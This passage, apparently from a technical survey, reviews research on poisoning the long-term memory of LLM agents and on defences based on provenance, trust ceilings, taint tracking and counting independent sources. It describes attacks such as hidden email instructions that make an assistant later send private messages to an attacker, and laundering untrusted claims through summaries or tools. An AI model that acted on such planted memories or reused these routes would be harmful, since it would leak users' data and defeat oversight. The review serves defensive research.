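The same harm can occur without an attacker. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really became an administrator, followed by talk on other subjects. In some, a later message in the same conversation revoked the role. Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In the others, the company revoked the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products still listed Alice as an administrator, and the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 (69%) and 12 of 16 with LangMem (75%).

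Preserving doubt would not have helped here, because the remark was true when the user made it. Kwon writes that the stored fact shows no trace of its age, but Mem0's version included the approximate date of the promotion. It did not record when anyone had last confirmed that the role was still current. LangMem's version contained "last week", which became wrong a week later. A refund agent that learned the 30-day rule from a manager's message would have the same problem if the shop announced the change to the rule elsewhere.

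These small, constructed scenarios do not show how often such failures happen in real use. Kwon ran the main tests at temperature zero, where a model gives essentially the same output each time, so identical percentages across models reflect a shared list of requests, and repeating a test would add little. Three models run at a higher temperature still treated hedged and unhedged claims differently.

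### Planting a memory for later use

An attack through memory has one more stage than an attack on retrieval. The agent has to store the planted claim, retrieve it in a later session and then act on it. If *i* is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the claim, *r* the share of those in which it later retrieves the claim, and *u* the share of those in which it acts on the claim, then

success rate for the whole attack = *i* × *r* × *u*.

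In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately for an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides text in a document, such as a news article or a code file, that a user then gives to an assistant. The text is designed to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The researchers used an automated search to find one reusable template for the hidden text, and tested it on 700 combinations of document and false memory.

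When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of those meant to trigger actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. These rates depend largely on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

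Once a false memory was stored, a separate model that chose which memories to retrieve picked it for 90 to 98% of related requests, but for only 3 to 18% of unrelated ones. In related agent tasks, the models then acted on it 60 to 89% of the time. For action memories in Claude Sonnet, the formula gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. Sonnet resisted false memories almost entirely at the storage step, and was much less selective about using those already stored.

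The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers had chosen these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

### How freely an agent writes and reads its memory

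*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the routes into memory by what causes the agent to write. An outside text may contain an instruction to remember something, or the agent's standing instructions may require it to save whatever seems relevant. The agent may also summarise a long conversation to free up space, which engineers call compaction, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. One of the nine weaknesses the paper identifies along these routes is that nothing checks a memory between the agent's decision to write it and its storage, which amounts to a missing promotion step.

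Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks of six types. The researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often the planted instruction reached memory and, in brackets, how often a stored instruction then affected a later session.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% (44%) | 43% (86%) |
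| Command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 68% (14%) | 76% (93%) |
| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45% (11%) | 85% (70%) |
| False fact with no command | 8% (6%) | 65% (42%) |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% (12%) | 73% (35%) |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | 58% (62%) |

Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw, compacts its memory after 2,200 characters and puts its stored notes into every new session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to these design choices. That is plausible, but the agents also differ in other ways, and the test did not change one feature at a time.

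The compaction result shows that counting repetitions is risky. The attacker states the same claim several times in different words, and the summarizing model treats the repetition as a sign of importance. Procedures in Hermes carry a further risk because the agent revises them after use and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. A harmful step can therefore seem better tested each time the agent performs it.

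The best of four existing attack detectors, run without retraining, caught 84% of the attacks with visible warning signs, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information, as a forged refund notice would. In tests involving email, Slack and web pages, the researchers pasted the attack into the input under a label and told the agent not to trust it. Real tools often include no such warning, so the rates could differ in practice.

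### One email, a hundred sessions later

Das and colleagues built their benchmark around Trojan Hippo, an attack that uses an AI assistant's memory to steal private information. The attacker sends one email to a user whose assistant reads their inbox. The assistant saves an instruction hidden in the email to its memory and carries on normally. When the user later mentions a sensitive subject, such as taxes or health, the instruction causes the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker. An attempt counts as successful only if all the personal details in that message reach the attacker.

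The table shows the success rate when 100 harmless sessions separated the email from the sensitive conversation. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using attacks developed for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved notes | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent conversations kept in the input | 100% | 60% | 35% |

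No memory design was safest for every model. The waiting period did not reliably protect the assistant either, since the attack's success rate with Gemini did not decline steadily between the first session and the hundredth. Results varied widely with the order of the harmless sessions. For the first two columns, an automated search with full knowledge of the assistant's instructions and tools had refined the emails for each memory design over up to 40 rounds. The lower figures for GPT-5 suggest that some of the attack's strength came from this tuning, but a search aimed at GPT-5 would probably have done better.

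Saving only what the user had typed cut the attack success rate with Gemini to between 5 and 10%. However, with search over past conversations, the assistant's score on tasks that required recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95 to 25%. A stricter policy blocked outgoing email in any session that had included untrusted content. It stopped every attack, but also prevented the assistant from reading an email and answering it in the same session. Jiang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on this benchmark with PerMIT, which asks for confirmation instead.

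### Earlier attacks and the effect of existing memories

An earlier paper, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumed that the attacker had more access and could write records directly to the agent's store. It also assumed that the user's request would contain a special phrase, which the researchers optimised so that the search would match any request containing it to the planted records. Between two and 20 planted records were enough to attack agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records.

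Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the need for direct access to the memory. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent uses the note in its reasoning and saves the exchange as an example. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes, until the memory holds normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and follows the same reasoning to B.

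Existing correct records can weaken the MINJA attack, much as genuine documents reduce the effect of planted ones in retrieval. In one hospital dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100. In a second medical dataset and a shopping task, the rate stayed above 80%.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a steeper fall in attack success. With an empty memory, MINJA succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records already stored, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%. The test used a weaker version of the attack, with two planted queries instead of 15, and only one pair of patients. Llama still stored nearly all the planted records but no longer acted on them, so a count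 of successful writes would not have shown the improvement.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

The headline figures from these studies measure different stages of an attack. The last column of the table gives the rate for the whole attack. For MPBench, this rate is the average of the results from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack.

| Study | Headline rate | What it counts | Whole attack |
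|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AgentPoison | over 80% | Requests for which every retrieved record was planted | 63% |
| Dong and colleagues, MINJA | 77% | Later questions answered with the attacker's reasoning | 77% |
| Dash and colleagues, MPBench | 50% | Planted instructions that reached memory | 5% (OpenClaw), 43% (Hermes) |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, sleeper poisoning | 60 to 89% | Related agent tasks affected after the memory was retrieved | 3 to 66% |
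| Das and colleagues, Trojan Hippo | 85 to 100% | Private messages sent to the attacker, in the most vulnerable memory design for each model | 15 to 100% across all designs |

The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an attack success rate above 80%, but in the detailed results only the retrieval rate, 81.2%, is that high. Even the last column does not rank the attacks by danger. Writing directly to a database is much harder than sending an email, and tricking an assistant into favouring a brand is easier than making it leak a tax return. The tests also used different models and different amounts of legitimate memory for the planted claim to compete with.

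*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by running five memory systems through the same 155 sequences of tasks. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. The benchmark reports both the share of sequences in which the attack worked at least once and the share of later tasks it affected. If an agent completes 20 tasks after reading a planted instruction and follows it in one of them, the attack counts as a success on the first measure and scores 5% on the second.

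Yang and colleagues also track whether the planted text spreads. An agent that follows a planted instruction may save a note about what it did, and that note can mislead it in later sessions even if someone has deleted the original instruction.

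## Recording where a claim came from and limiting its trust

Provenance is a record of where each claim came from and which steps it passed through. A system needs this record to find notes an agent wrote after following a planted instruction, or to distrust them from the start. The record also lets the system limit how much it trusts a claim, however convincing the wording.

### What the record contains

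A usable record holds the channel through which a claim arrived, its author, the time, and the steps by which it was derived. For the refund message, the channel might be the shop's public mailbox, and the author is the sender, if the mail system can verify the address. The record needs both the time the message arrived and the date the 60-day period takes effect. If the agent stores a summary instead of the email, the record must link the summary to the email.

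Each memory entry in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records its writer (the user, an agent, a tool or an outside party), the time, a trust level, and the earlier entries it draws on, with an estimate of how much each one influenced it. It also holds digital fingerprints of the source data and of the model's full input when it wrote the entry. The writer signs the entry cryptographically, and the system adds it to a log that nobody can edit without detection.

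A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the idea came from. Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks, and checking signatures alone stopped only the one in which an unregistered writer planted the text. In the other two, the poisoned entry carried a genuine signature from a trusted writer, such as the agent itself.

Raja's *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a separate design that adds the dates between which a claim is valid and a pointer to the claim that replaced it. Raja also recommends recording early, because capturing each step as it happens takes almost no effort and nobody can reliably reconstruct steps that a store didn't record.

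### Keeping the record out of the attacker's reach

An attacker who writes a message controls its wording, its stated source and how many times it repeats a claim, so a system cannot safely use any of these to decide how far to trust the message. In Kwon's tests, agents accepted a false claim attributed to a forged "system of record" as readily as a plain false claim.

Confident wording is just as easy to fake. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a language model estimate the reliability of claims from words such as "maybe" or "confirmed". False claims written in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, while hedged false claims scored 0.25. Singh wrote both the false claims and the scoring method, so the result doesn't show that any particular product would fail, but anyone who controls the text can control a score based on its wording.

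Filtering memory entries by apparent usefulness also fails, because attackers write poisoned entries to look useful. In *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), planted entries still succeeded often when the filter considered only usefulness. Adding a penalty for doubtful origin reduced their success rate to zero. The weights in that penalty are fixed, so an attacker cannot shift them by feeding the system examples.

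The software around the model therefore has to fill in the provenance fields, based on the channel the data came through. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested asking the model to mention sources in the memory text instead. On 30 constructed attacks, the agents still carried out the attacker's action 97% of the time with one small model and 100% with another. When a separate program checked fields that the model could not edit, no attack succeeded.

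### The minimum rule

Singh's memory system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as 90% for a refund period of 30 days and 10% for 60. It assigns each new observation a reliability *r*, where

*r* = min(provenance, content).

A claim's trust score is the lower of its provenance score, which depends only on the channel, and its content score, which depends on how sure the text sounds. A web page from a channel with a provenance score of 0.2 therefore gets 0.2 even if its wording scores 0.96, and a hedged remark from a highly trusted channel gets the low score of its wording.

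Nous treats *r* as the probability that a source reports the true value, and spreads the remaining 1 − *r* evenly over the other values. If there are *k* possible values, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the reported value against any other by

*g* = *r*(*k* − 1) / (1 − *r*).

*m* repetitions multiply the odds by *g*<sup>*m*</sup>. With two possible values, *g* is *r*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.5, *g* is 1, so the claim leaves the odds unchanged however often the source repeats it. When *r* is below 0.5, each repetition lowers the odds.

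Singh tested this in a simulation. Four trusted observations first established the true value, and an attacker then added false observations through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won across 400 trials.

| Memory strategy | 1 false observation | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
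| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh removed the difference in trust between the sources, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the provenance ceiling. But Singh assigned the ceilings by hand and assumed they were right, so the test doesn't show that a real system would rate its channels correctly. The rule also reduces accuracy when a true correction arrives through a low-trust channel.

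According to Singh, the defence holds at any volume when the ceiling is 0.5 or lower and fails when it is above about 0.55. The gap between the two figures probably reflects the number of repetitions in the flood. At 0.55, each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.22. If the four trusted observations each had a reliability of 0.9 and the odds were even beforehand, an attacker would need 44 repetitions to overturn them. At 0.51 the attacker would need 220, which a program that posts automatically could still produce.

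The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible values. *g* exceeds 1 whenever *r* is greater than 1/*k*, so the limit is 0.33 with three values and 0.1 with ten. With ten possible refund periods, a source with a reliability of 0.2 more than doubles the odds of its claim each time it repeats it (*g* = 2.25), and 22 repetitions outweigh four trusted observations with a reliability of 0.9. Nous adds a value to its list when somebody first mentions it, so an attacker might lower the limit by inventing more refund periods. Singh's flood repeated a single false value and did not test this.

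The formula also has the opposite weakness, because Nous counts a report as evidence against what it states when *r* is below 1/*k*. With two values and a ceiling of 0.2, each web page that correctly gives 30 days divides the odds of 30 days by four. Seven such pages would cancel the four trusted observations, so an attacker could discredit the true value by repeating it. A designer can avoid both problems by setting *r* to exactly 1/*k* for every channel below the trusted level. Claims from those channels then leave the odds unchanged, which amounts to quarantine.

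### How laundering defeats the ceiling

A trust ceiling based on the last channel fails when the claim passes through a trusted one first. Singh sent the same false observations through a tool the agent trusted, which had read the attacker's data. They received the tool's high ceiling, and the attack succeeded in 100% of trials. Singh repeated the test with a small coding assistant. A false claim that a project had "migrated to MongoDB" changed the assistant's answer every time it came through the tool, but not when it came from the web.

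The remedy is taint tracking, which keeps the untrusted label on everything derived from an untrusted source. When the laundered claims kept the low trust ceiling of their true origin, the attack's success rate returned to zero. Singh described what taint tracking would have to do but did not build it. The experiment supplied the correct label, and determining that label is the difficult part in a real system.

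An agent can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy just by taking notes, without using any tool. Xu and colleagues had language models condense outside content into memories, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes and did not mention sources. On tasks derived from AgentDojo, a standard security benchmark for agents, 96 to 100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's own history or as an established procedure. With one small model, only 8% of the attacks led to the harmful action, but 99% of the notes no longer showed where their content came from. A test that counted only harmful actions would have missed most of the damage to the memory.

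Agents without a memory feature have the same problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines coding agents, which have to summarise a long session when it fills the model's input. A designer can add a check where a memory manager selects what to store, but a summariser has to process the whole session. Combining the session into one text mixes the user's words with those of any file or web page the agent has read.

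### Binding authority to origin

Several designs carry the label through these steps. In Xu and colleagues' design, each claim within a memory has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. This limit also applies to output from trusted tools, because authenticating a tool shows which program produced the output, not whether the data it read was trustworthy. Before the agent acts, a program compares the authority of the relevant claims with the risk of the action. Outside content can justify a read action, but sending an email or making a payment requires a recorded confirmation from the user.

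The result depends on how complete and accurate the labels are. When 20% of the provenance fields were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 9% of the attacks succeeded. PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, has a related safeguard. Text composed by the agent gets its own label and cannot be used to endorse anything.

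In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) fixes a memory's authority when the agent saves the memory. A monitor outside the model labels the memory according to the channel its information came through. A note based on untrusted text stays untrusted however the agent rephrases it. The monitor cannot track data inside most tools, so it labels a tool's output as untrusted if any of the input was untrusted. This rule cannot cause untrusted data to be labeled as trusted, though it will sometimes label clean data as untrusted.

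A payment or similar action can rely on a value from an untrusted source only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. Each authorisation works once, for a specific recipient and amount, so an attacker cannot reuse it for another payment.

Louck ran the same attacks on eight models with different defences in place. The last column covers legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

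| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Score the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow links to earlier entries | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Bind authority to origin | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros in the last row largely follow from the design, because the monitor had correct labels and the rule forbids actions based on untrusted values. The final column is more informative, since a system that refused everything would also stop every attack. Legitimate requests without independent support always needed the user's confirmation, and Louck did not measure how often such requests would occur in practice. The labels also remained intact in a test with Mem0, because the monitor kept them outside the text that Mem0 rewrote. Attacks in that test succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none with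 it.

Louck also checked the rule formally, using a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted memory led to an action without the required approval. With decisions based on content instead, the program found a violation in three steps: the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. A further check showed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Extending the result to systems of any size relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

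All of this assumes that the monitor labels each channel correctly, and the rule covers only actions. It would stop a shop's agent from paying out on day 45 because of a forged email, but not from telling customers that they have 60 days. To prevent that as well, the shop would have to quarantine the claim until somebody approved it.

### Following the chain of notes

MemLineage has to work out which earlier entries influenced a new one. In its simplest setting, it counts everything the agent had just retrieved as an influence. Untrusted labels then always carry over, but they also spread to entries that made no use of the untrusted text. In a more selective setting, a second language model rates each entry's influence from 0 to 1, and the new entry takes the least trusted label among entries rated above a threshold.

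Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label persists through a chain of any length if every rating in the chain is above the threshold. In practice, the ratings may fall as summaries get further from the source. In one scripted example, the first rating is 0.9 and each later one is 70% of the one before, so the fifth is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains for four rounds of summarising and disappears in the fifth. The system then finds no strong influence and marks the entry as trusted by default.

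A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded origin. This closes the gap for notes whose sources the agent failed to declare, but it also blocks ordinary reminders that a user typed directly. Lowering the threshold addresses the problem with long chains, but it makes more notes untrusted. Louck's figure of 47% comes from a simplified version of this approach with the trusting default, so it does not measure MemLineage's software. When Louck changed the default to refusal, laundering by summary stopped working, but laundering through a trusted tool still succeeded in 74% of attempts.

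MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks at its simplest setting. Evidence from live models is more limited. In one workflow, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage.

The most useful result for a working agent comes from 13 legitimate tasks that mix trusted and untrusted text. Refusing every sensitive action completed none of them. MemLineage can instead check the origin of each detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, and replace an attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. This completed nine of the tasks and blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

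### Grading the people and programs in the chain

These labels depend on the type of channel, but sources of the same type can differ greatly in reliability. Raja adapts a method from hadith scholarship, the study of reports about the sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars recorded the full chain of narrators who had passed on each report and graded each narrator for honesty and precision. In Raja's version, the narrators are sources, text extractors, language models and human contributors. A chain gets the grade of its weakest member, and a missing step makes the chain weak.

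This is also a minimum, but over measured track records. Raja grades each narrator separately by subject, and each new model version starts ungraded. The strict minimum applies to steps that can only lose information, such as extracting text from a file. A language model can also repair an earlier error, so Raja lets it raise a claim's grade, but only up to the model's own grade and only with independent support. Several independent chains can also upgrade a claim.

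Raja tested the method on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks after inserting errors at known rates. The system quarantined 4,057 claims because their chains included a narrator it had rejected. Most of these claims were probably correct, since the rejected narrator was designed to corrupt only 15% of what it handled. The system worked out three of the four narrators' grades from audits, but it never graded the worst one, which corrupted 18% of its claims, because too few of those claims appeared in the audit sample.

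The system released no claims containing an inserted error, but in the main comparison it released at most 4.8% of all claims. The separate content check was inconclusive for most ordinary textbook prose, so nearly all the other claims waited for review or stayed in quarantine.

An attacker can also build a good track record. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) raises or lowers an agent's trust score according to its behaviour. In one simulation, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for another 100. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, low enough for the system to block it, but the first false memories entered the store while its score was still high.

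*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) derives reputation from the documents themselves, using a version of PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A language model judges whether a newer document continues the discussion in an older one and, if so, counts this as a citation. The score also reflects the document's age and its authors' earlier work. The system retrieves twice as many passages as required and keeps the half with the highest scores.

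On a poisoned set of web questions, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. The dataset had no authors or dates, so this experiment did not test the parts of the score that use them. In a small demonstration, an attacker described a domain as harmless on a blog before using it for malware. The model repeated the claim when run without AuthRank but answered that it did not know when AuthRank was added.

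Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a new report from an unknown author gets a low score, and they did not measure how many genuine reports the method suppresses. Citation scoring puts new documents at a disadvantage because only later documents can cite them. On the day the shop announces the 60-day period, the notice has no citations, while the old page may have been gathering them for years. Lowering the old page's score for age helps little at the decay rate they used, because a page a year past its relevance period keeps 88% of its citation score. An established author would raise the notice's score, but only if the system can verify who wrote it.

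The method also assumes that attackers won't manipulate the scores. Because it infers citations from text, an attacker could inflate the scores by publishing several documents that build on one another. AuthRank is therefore better suited to ranking search results than to deciding which claims become authoritative.

### The refund message by three routes

The agent might read the same sentence, "Confirmed: the refund period is now 60 days", in an email, on a web page and in a policy file signed by the shop's management. The ceilings below are illustrative. The content score is the one Singh measured for confident wording.

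| Route | Provenance ceiling | Content score | Reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the public mailbox | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 | Stays in quarantine |
| Page found on the web | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.2 | Stays in quarantine |
| Policy file with a valid signature | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Can go forward for approval |

Fifty more emails would not change the first result, as long as the system treats claims from that channel as uninformative. If the agent summarises the email in its own notes, the summary keeps the ceiling of 0.3. A signed draft saying the period "may be extended to 60 days" would score about 0.25, because uncertain wording can lower trust in a claim even when its source is good.

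The email may well be genuine, and the agent can use it as a reason to look for the policy file. But the agent must not copy the number into that file, so it should not hold the key that signs policies. If it did, a number from a forged email could end up with a valid management signature.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a file still applies. Last winter's file, signed for a temporary 60-day offer, would still pass the check today. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a similar weakness in users' instructions, where a check of origin alone accepts a genuine message that somebody has replayed or taken out of order. The agent therefore has to compare the file's version, dates and scope with the current rule. Even then, the new file contradicts the 30 days in memory. Raja's scheme sends a contradiction from a fully reliable chain to a person for review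 and keeps one from a weak chain in quarantine.

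## Counting independent sources instead of repetitions

A customer's email that gives a new refund period of 60 days stays in quarantine, because anyone could have written it. If a second customer, a discount website and a comparison site also give 60 days, the change looks much more likely. How much more likely depends on whether these sources found out separately or repeated one another.

### What each additional source adds

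The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. A source's likelihood ratio is the probability that it would report the claim if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would report it if the claim were false. For *n* independent sources with the same likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives

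posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose the shop rarely changes its terms, so the agent starts with a 10% belief that the period is now 60 days. If a source would report the change 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not, its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. One such report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

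| Sources giving 60 days | Belief if all are independent | Belief if all copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 31% |

Two honest websites will usually agree because both report the truth, and they can still be independent. They are dependent if they also tend to be wrong about the same claims. More exactly, sources are independent if, once you know whether a claim is true, learning what one source reported doesn't help you predict what the others reported.

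The prior and the likelihood ratio are both estimates, but an error in the count usually distorts the belief more. With a prior of 10%, lowering the ratio from 4 to 3 reduces the belief after five independent sources from 99% to 96%. Mistaking five copies of one source for five independent sources raises it from 31% to 99%. The prior matters more for surprising claims: with a prior of 1%, three independent sources raise the belief to only 39%.

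### Majority votes and blocs

The theory behind counting independent sources dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who decide independently and are each more likely than not to be right. As *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) summarises his result, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 94% of the time, and in a group of nine, 98%.

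Those figures are averages over all possible votes. Once the votes are in, only the margin matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)<sup>*d*</sup>),

where *p* is each adviser's chance of being right, *q* is 1 − *p*, and *d* is the difference between the two sides. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in about 94% of cases, but after a vote of 8 to 6 the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. The formula is the odds calculation with a prior of 50%, and each opposing vote cancels a supporting one. Ten sources against eight therefore support a claim no better than two sources against none.

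Copies can make a larger group less accurate than a smaller one. If nine web pages each have an 80% chance of being right, but four of them are copies of a fifth, those five pages always agree and always form the majority. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time, no better than a single page. Deleting the four copies leaves five independent pages, whose majority is right 94% of the time.

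Kaniovski (2008) proved a related result for juries whose members are equally competent and whose votes are correlated. Positive correlation makes the jury less accurate, and adding members can lower its accuracy further until it reaches a certain size, after which more members raise it again. Negative correlation, where one member tends to be right when another is wrong, makes a jury more accurate. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Krishna Ladha worked out in 1992 how dependent a group's votes can be, given its average competence, before its majority stops outperforming the average voter.

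### Effective support

Most real sources fall somewhere between fully independent and exact copies. Effective support is the number of independent sources that would carry about the same weight as the *n* sources actually found. A rough estimate is

effective support = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two sources, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they are always wrong together. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects a sample for people who resemble one another. The table uses effective support in place of *n* in the odds calculation, with the same 10% prior and likelihood ratio of 4. The last column gives 1/*ρ*, the limit that no number of further sources can exceed.

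| Correlation *ρ* | Effective support of five sources | Belief | Limit on effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 94% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 78% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 53% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand sources cannot raise the belief above 64%.

Language models that check one another's work can make the same mistakes, so their votes may not count as independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five judges supplied 90% of that figure. By the same formula, adding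 any number of similar judges would not raise it above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and giving the better judges more weight closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the gap on this set, and two further sets gave similar values for effective support. If an agent shows five models its evidence and asks whether the refund period has changed, it should count their answers as about two opinions on that evidence, and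 the answers add no new evidence.

The formula treats every pair of sources as equally correlated, but two reseller sites may copy each other while a third does its own research. Kohli got almost the same answer (2.16) for a panel of models using a method that allows unequal correlations, but correlations would vary more in a mixture of copies and independent sources.

Pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how often a majority is right, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* points out. If three sources are each right 75% of the time and are fully independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. If we know only that no two of them are correlated, their majority could be right anywhere from 81% to 94% of the time, depending on how often all three are wrong at once.

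For security, the main gap is that *ρ* is an average over many claims. An attacker can plant the same sentence in several otherwise independent sources, and for that sentence the correlation is 1. The formula can therefore help estimate how much a fixed group of sources or models is worth, but judging one claim requires finding out where it came from.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Websites rarely list the sources of their data. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a method for inferring copying from the data alone. A question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so two accurate, independent sources will often give the same true answer but rarely the same false one. Shared false answers are therefore much better evidence of copying than shared true ones.

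In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and only the first source is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth copied the third, with some errors, so a simple vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. The copying can be detected because these three sources share several false entries. The first and second sources also agree on three entries, but all of those are true.

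The method compares how likely the observed agreement is with and without copying. For their main test, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 possible false answers, and that copiers copy 80% of their entries. With these settings, each shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared true answer multiplies them by 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5. A single shared mistake can therefore outweigh three disagreements. If there are only nine plausible false answers, as there might be for a refund period, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 36.

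A copier may still have checked some entries, so the method reduces its vote instead of discarding it. If copiers copy 80% of what they publish, a page known to have copied another counts as 0.2 of a vote. One original and four copies then count as 1.8 votes, which gives a belief of 57% in the refund example. This is higher than the 31% for pure copies because the method assumes each copier did some checking of its own. A weight of 0.2 is probably too high for automatically generated pages.

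Finding copies requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires knowing which sources are copies. The program therefore estimates both repeatedly until the results settle. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), a later account of the method, stresses that it must allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the first vote, the program accepts its errors as true, and the copies no longer appear to share any mistakes.

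Researchers tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with correct authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weight sources by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discount copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and treat similar spellings as partial agreement | 89% |

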